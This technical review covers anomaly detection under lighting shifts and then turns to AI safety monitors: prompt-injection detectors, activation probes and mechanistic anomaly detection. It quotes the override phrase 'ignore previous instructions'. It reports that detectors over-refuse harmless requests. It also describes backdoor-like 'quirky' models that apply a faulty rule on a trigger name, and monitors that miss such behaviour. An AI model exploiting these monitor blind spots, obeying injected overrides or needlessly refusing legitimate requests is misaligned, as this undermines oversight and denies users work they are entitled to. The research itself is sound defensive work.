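SPARC, from Han and colleagues, uses between two and eight verified normal images from the new conditions and assumes that the differences between them are nuisance. At each position in the image, it averages their features and finds the directions in which they differ. With k images there are at most k − 1 such directions. It then corrects the features f of a test patch by

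f_corrected = f − V Vᵀ(f − m)

where m is the average and the columns of V are the directions. For detectors that store normal examples, SPARC applies the same correction to those examples and rebuilds the reference.

Suppose two new normal images have shape and brightness values of (1, 2) and (1, 6) at some position. They differ only in brightness, and their average is (1, 4). SPARC moves a defect-free part at (1, 9) to (1, 4) and a scratched part at (4, 5) to (4, 4). Brightness no longer affects the comparison, and the scratched part still differs from the normal average by the full 3 in shape.

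SPARC complements Renormaly's use of new images. If a dimmer lamp darkens every part by the same amount, the new images don't differ from one another in brightness, so SPARC leaves the shift in place, while Renormaly's offset would remove it.

Han and colleagues tested SPARC with seven detectors whose scores depend on the corrected features. With eight images, the average gain over AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2 was 13.8 points of AUROC. Most of the gain on MVTec AD 2, however, disappears in a stricter test. That collection shows the same scenes in several kinds of light, so a scene used for calibration can appear again among the test images. When Han and colleagues excluded every photograph of the calibration scenes from the test, the gains in points were:

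| Detector | MVTec AD 2, main test | MVTec AD 2, unseen scenes only | AeBAD-S, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 | +14.5 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 | +8.2 |

The average gain on MVTec AD 2 falls from about 18 points to less than 2, probably because the differences between eight scenes include each scene's peculiarities as well as the effects of light. Removing these differences makes other photographs of the same scenes look more normal. The stricter test is a better guide to what a factory would gain, because a production line mostly inspects parts it hasn't photographed before. Han and colleagues, however, regard the main test as a match for the intended use, in which a few images from a batch calibrate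 the detector for the rest of that batch.

SubspaceAD is the exception. Under new lighting on AeBAD-S, its AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.897, and under a new viewpoint from 0.756 to 0.810. It also kept a gain of 5.4 points on unseen scenes, which suggests that SPARC can remove a real lighting effect for some detectors.

Han and colleagues also measured how much of a defect SPARC deletes. They took the difference between defective patches and the average new normal image, and calculated the share of its energy that lay in the removed directions. If defects pointed in random directions, the share would be at most 0.46%. The measured shares were 11.9% on MVTec AD 2, 6.4% on AeBAD-S, and 19.5% on VisA, which has no deliberate change of conditions.

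Removing part of a defect's signal can still help if sound patches lose more of theirs. On MVTec AD 2, the gap between defective and sound patches' distances from the average grew by 52%, though the main test's repeated scenes probably inflate that figure too. On VisA, the correction removed almost a fifth of the defect energy with practically no benefit, as the gap grew by only 0.3%. In one of the worst cases, PatchCore with CLIP features lost 16 points of AUROC on a collection of bolts, ribbons, sponges and tape photographed without any deliberate change.

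A defective part among the calibration images weakens SPARC's correction, because SPARC then treats the defect as one of the differences to remove. On MVTec AD 2, the correction raised PatchCore's AUROC by 14.8 points when all eight calibration parts were sound, by 11.7 when one was defective, and by 2.6 when three were. With four defective parts, it lowered the AUROC by 1.7 points. SPARC also requires the same position to show the same area of the object in every image, which limits its use when parts lie at different angles.

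### When a filter mistakes a defect for the light

*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tries to separate shift from defect within a single test image, without any new normal images. The method subtracts the nearest normal patch from each of the image's 256 patches and arranges the differences as the rows of a matrix R. It then approximates R as the sum of two matrices, L and S. L should contain patterns that many patches share, such as the effect of a dim lamp. S should be zero except on a few patches, such as those with a scratch. The image's score is the average length of the five longest rows of S.

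The method finds L and S by minimising

½‖R − L − S‖² + 10‖L‖_* + 8 Σᵢ‖Sᵢ‖

The second term favours an L made of few patterns, and the third favours an S with few active rows. In each step of the calculation, the third term shortens every remaining row by 8. A row of length 10 shrinks to 2, and a row of length 7 shrinks to 0, so a faint defect can vanish along with the light.

Muhamath chose the filter's settings on the MVTec AD bottles and tested it on the same bottles with artificial noise. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean normal bottles, the false-alarm rate under noise was 100% without the filter and 5% with it. This is one of the few direct measurements of false alarms for any of these remedies, but we can't judge from it how well the filter works on data that wasn't used to choose its settings.

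With the settings fixed, Muhamath then tested other images:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S, all defects | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| AeBAD-S, ablation | 0.536 | 0.661 |
| AeBAD-S, fracture | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| AeBAD-S, groove | 0.633 | 0.738 |
| AeBAD-S, breakdown | 0.889 | 0.780 |
| Four other MVTec AD categories, clean | 0.989 | 0.913 |
| The same four categories, with noise | 0.988 | 0.893 |

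The filter improved the average result on AeBAD-S but lowered the result on breakdown, the defect type the unfiltered detector found most easily, by 11 points. An operator whose blades mostly fail that way would be worse off with the filter. On the four other MVTec AD categories, the filter made detection worse even on noisy images, because noise had barely affected the unfiltered detector.

Muhamath's measurements on the bottles explain why the separation fails. Noisy normal images needed about 48 patterns on average to account for 90% of the energy in their differences, and defective images needed about 43. The noisy images should have needed fewer if shared patterns were a sign of shift. Spatial extent was only a slightly better guide, with 80% of the energy taking up 174 of the 256 patches in noisy normal images and 142 in defective ones. Renormaly's cap also relies on shifts being widespread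 and defects local, so the same overlap could weaken it, although the cap removes only the excess energy.

A weighted mixture of S and L recovered most of the loss on the clean images (AUROC 0.974) but lost part of the gain on AeBAD-S (0.708). Muhamath advises against using the filtered score by default.

### When does removing a direction also remove the defect?

Any defect that shows partly along a removed direction loses that part of its signal. Whether the detector gets worse depends on how much sound parts vary in the same direction. Suppose a defect changes both shape and brightness by 2, and shape varies among sound parts with a standard deviation of 1. For a detector that weights the two features in the best way, the AUROCs are:

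| Standard deviation of brightness among sound parts | With brightness | Without brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (steady light) | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| 10 (changing light) | 0.922 | 0.921 |

Removing brightness lowers performance by almost 6 points in steady light but barely changes it in changing light, where brightness had already stopped being useful. A plain distance detector, which doesn't weight the features, would gain from the removal in changing light. This pattern fits ShiftSplit-AD's losses on clean images and the advantage of a cap that acts only when the energy exceeds its usual level.

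Subtracting one fixed offset from every image carries less risk, because it preserves all the differences between parts. If a burn darkens a whole part, the part will still look darker than other parts under the same lamp. In Renormaly's tests, the offset provided most of the benefit of using new images. With four new images, also removing the directions in which they differed added only 0.4 points on AeBAD-S and 0.9 on RobustAD.

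But a fixed offset works only while the conditions stay the same. A factory that replaces its lamps once a year can photograph a few sound parts each time to update the offset. Where daylight changes from one part to the next, no single offset fits, and the operator has to discount brightness. The detector would then miss a burn that only makes the part darker.

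## Do detectors that screen language-model inputs make the same mistake?

Many language-model services first screen each input with a detector for harmful requests and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that tries to make the model abandon its instructions, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". But a programmer may ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that ProtectAIv2, an open-source detector, treated a question like this as an attack. They call this problem over-defence.

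Most of these detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless text. They raise false alarms because harmless sentences look like known attacks, whereas a factory detector raises them because parts without defects look unfamiliar. The text classifiers' mistake is closer to that of the bird classifier that relied on water in the background.

Suppose "ignore" occurs in 30% of attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. The word's presence then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30, so it is a useful feature for a classifier to learn. But if only one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 97% of inputs containing "ignore" are still harmless.

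### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

To measure over-defence, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless text, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the remaining trigger words, and people checked the results. NotInject has 339 sentences, split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words.

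The next table converts their accuracies into error rates. The other harmless inputs come from two existing benchmarks.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless inputs | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
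| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2 gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because its false-alarm rate triples when trigger words are present. PromptGuard's 99.1% false-alarm rate on NotInject is weaker evidence, since it also flags most other harmless inputs. LlamaGuard3 hardly ever flags a NotInject sentence, but it misses almost three-quarters of the attacks.

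Li and Liu train their own detector, InjecGuard, in the ordinary way and then feed it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any entry that the detector flags reveals a bias. They then use GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain the flagged entries, and retrain the detector from scratch with these sentences included. The new sentences put suspicious words in harmless contexts, a combination that was rare in the original training data.

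Training with the extra sentences cut the false-alarm rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and slightly raised the share of attacks caught, from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method for reducing reliance on shortcuts cut false alarms about as much, to 13.3%, but caught only 65.5% of attacks. When Li and Liu fine-tuned the finished detector on the new sentences instead of training from scratch, the false-alarm rate was still 31.9%.

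Some of the improvement may come from the test's design. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and the NotInject sentences, from similar instructions, so InjecGuard's training data included text much like the test. InjecGuard still flags 14.3% of the other harmless inputs, more than ProtectAIv2 does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the method and test set under the name *PIGuard*.

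Newer detectors do much better on NotInject, but some still respond to the number of trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.5%. Each group has 113 sentences, so Qwen3Guard's rise amounts to only four sentences. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector could also get a perfect score by flagging very little.

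### Do classifiers inside the model read meaning or wording?

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. An operator can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations instead of running a separate detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from a diagnostic tool into working safety monitors, which need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. If the model understands a request, its activations might also reveal whether the request is harmful, however it is worded.

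In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the collections they were trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time. This shows that wording is enough to separate the collections, but not that the probes relied on it.

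A more direct test kept the form of each harmful request and changed its meaning. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. It then paraphrased the harmless versions, keeping their meaning but changing the sentence pattern. The table shows how often the probes flagged these harmless requests, which came from two collections of harmful ones, AdvBench and HarmBench:

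| Model | AdvBench, words replaced | AdvBench, also paraphrased | HarmBench, words replaced | HarmBench, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The meaning was harmless in every column, so the large differences come from how GPT-4o phrased the request. Paraphrasing may also have made the text more like the harmless training examples in ways other than sentence pattern. Even so, the differences are strong evidence that these probes did not mainly respond to harm. Using activations from earlier layers did not help on unfamiliar collections, and a more flexible classifier still flagged most of the requests with replaced words.

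After training on one set of forbidden questions, the same probes missed most harmful requests from other collections, catching at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes had therefore learned to use something other than the harm that the models could recognise.

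### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

Wang and colleagues also report false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. But *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports rates of only 0% to 1.2% on the same set with a different kind of probe. These probes take the largest value of each activation across the words of a request, then score how far the result lies along the line from the average harmless request to the average harmful one.

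These probes did much worse when harmful and legitimate requests were similar. Schwarz assembled 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, that shared a topic and had a similar form. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it after an attack. Across five language models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad collections and 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. With thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests in the broad collections, they blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70.

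The harmful request still scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and a malware analyst's legitimate request scores 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its legitimate partner scores 3. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 4 blocks the analyst and a threshold of 8 lets the fraudster through. The topic shifts both scores in a pair, much as the dim lamp shifted the scores of both sound and cracked tiles.

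Schwarz also trained classifiers on only words or strings of letters. Their AUROC fell from at least 0.976 on the broad collections to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to chance. The activation probes did clearly better on the pairs, so they must have used more than these word and letter patterns.

Better training data helped a great deal. For three of the models, Schwarz fitted probes to about 3,000 requests from 43 varied categories and corrected for how much each activation normally varies. These probes, which were not trained on any of the pairs, caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On three further sets of pairs, they blocked only 5% to 14% of the legitimate requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

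Classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. A similarly trained classifier that used only words reached 0.955. Even carefully matched pairs therefore contain clues in their wording, so a high score on them doesn't prove that a probe has learned what makes a request harmful.

### When the source of a text gives away its label

Collections of attacks and of harmless text also differ in format. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections, 11 of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe can therefore often label a text correctly just by recognising which collection it came from. Recognising the collection is easy, since a classifier did so from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with 89% accuracy.

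Fomin trained probes on all but one of the collections and tested them on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912, and for three other models it fell to between 0.829 and 0.920. The probe's false alarm rate on harmless emails from the company Enron was 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had trained on none, although the two tests used different samples of emails.

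Seven standard remedies, including reweighting and training the network to hide which collection an input came from, failed to close the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the collection lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks but fell by 34.4 points on another, which suggests that some of those directions also carried information about attacks. Removing the 14 most suspicious features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, though other features may have supplied the same information.

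A model can often judge a request correctly when asked, so asking it before reading its activations might help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the input as malicious or harmless. On collections left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no meaning attached to either letter, raised it by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking the model to classify, whether or not the request mentions harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

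Other recent evidence is more favourable to probes. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes beat a word-based classifier on a source outside their training data. With Llama, a probe that read only the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.983 whether the response would be unsafe. It also separated safe from unsafe responses when every request was harmful, which a probe that detected only harmful-sounding requests could not have done.

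### Where text differs from images

The wording of a request is partly a nuisance feature and partly evidence of an attack. An ideal tile detector would disregard the lamp completely, but an ideal injection detector has to consider the word "ignore", because attackers use it to give the instruction that makes the text an attack. This may be why the general method against shortcuts made InjecGuard miss so many attacks, while adding harmless sentences with the same words did not.

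Text detectors also have an advantage over detectors in a factory that has only sound parts, because they can learn from labelled examples of both attacks and harmless sentences. An engineer who finds a suspicious word can collect examples of each that contain it, so the classifier has to learn from the rest of the sentence.

Whether a request is harmful can depend on facts outside its text. Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I is the intention behind it and C is the context, such as whether the sender is authorised. Two people can send the same request to analyse a piece of malware, one working for a hospital's security team and the other for a criminal group. No representation of the text alone can separate them, just as no image detector can find a scratch that the lighting hides.

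### Detectors that learn only from normal examples

Some text detectors do work like factory detectors. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three networks turn each prompt into a representation, and the detector measures how well a new prompt fits among its neighbours in the safe collection. At a threshold that catches 95% of offensive texts in one benchmark, it flags 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best existing safety model. (They call this figure FPR95, but here it is a false-alarm rate, unlike in the image papers.)

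The safe prompts in this test come from collections of instructions and questions, while the offensive texts come from a different source. A detector that recognised only the type of text would also do well. To rule this out, the test would need harmless texts from the same source as the offensive ones. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer needless refusals on OR-Bench, a test designed to measure them. This result is better evidence that the detector tolerates harmless requests.

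Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a model's behaviour by looking for unusual internal processing, which might show that the model produced its answer in a way its supervisors would not accept. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They fitted detectors to activations from easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

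A detector could pass this test by noticing that the name Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore introduced 16 names for each role and tested the detector only on names it had not seen. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every task except one kind of arithmetic. In the original version, only the anomalies had an unfamiliar name, so a detector that reacted to unfamiliar names looked better than it was. Outside the test, the same reaction would cause a false alarm whenever a normal prompt contained a new name.

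The detectors flagged cases where the faulty rule gives the right answer about as readily as cases where it gives the wrong one. With Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.828 when the Alice and Bob answers agreed and 0.790 when they differed. Alarms on correct answers are false for an operator who cares only about wrong answers, but they are correct for one who wants to know when a model uses a faulty rule, if the detector was reacting to the rule rather than the name.

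The answers to the science questions were another nuisance feature, since more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A normal hard question therefore differed from the detector's normal examples in its answer as well as its difficulty. The average AUROC for Mistral on this task was only 0.524, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in answers may have contributed to the low score. But the average was 0.909 on questions about city populations, which had a similar imbalance. They don't report false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold.

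Results varied just as much between tasks and models. Detectors often separated the two roles perfectly on arithmetic, but with Llama 3.1 8B their average AUROC on questions about population and sentiment was close to 0.5, although the model had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had hoped that measuring how internal parts of the model affect its answer would help, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that those methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

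EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the variation to a simple ratio:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance of the activations

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two roles. If the averages are 1 apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.01, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked well when S was below that value. As with the defect among 100 nuisance features, ordinary variation between questions hides the difference between the roles. Llama had a lower S than Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and then gave the work a lower priority.
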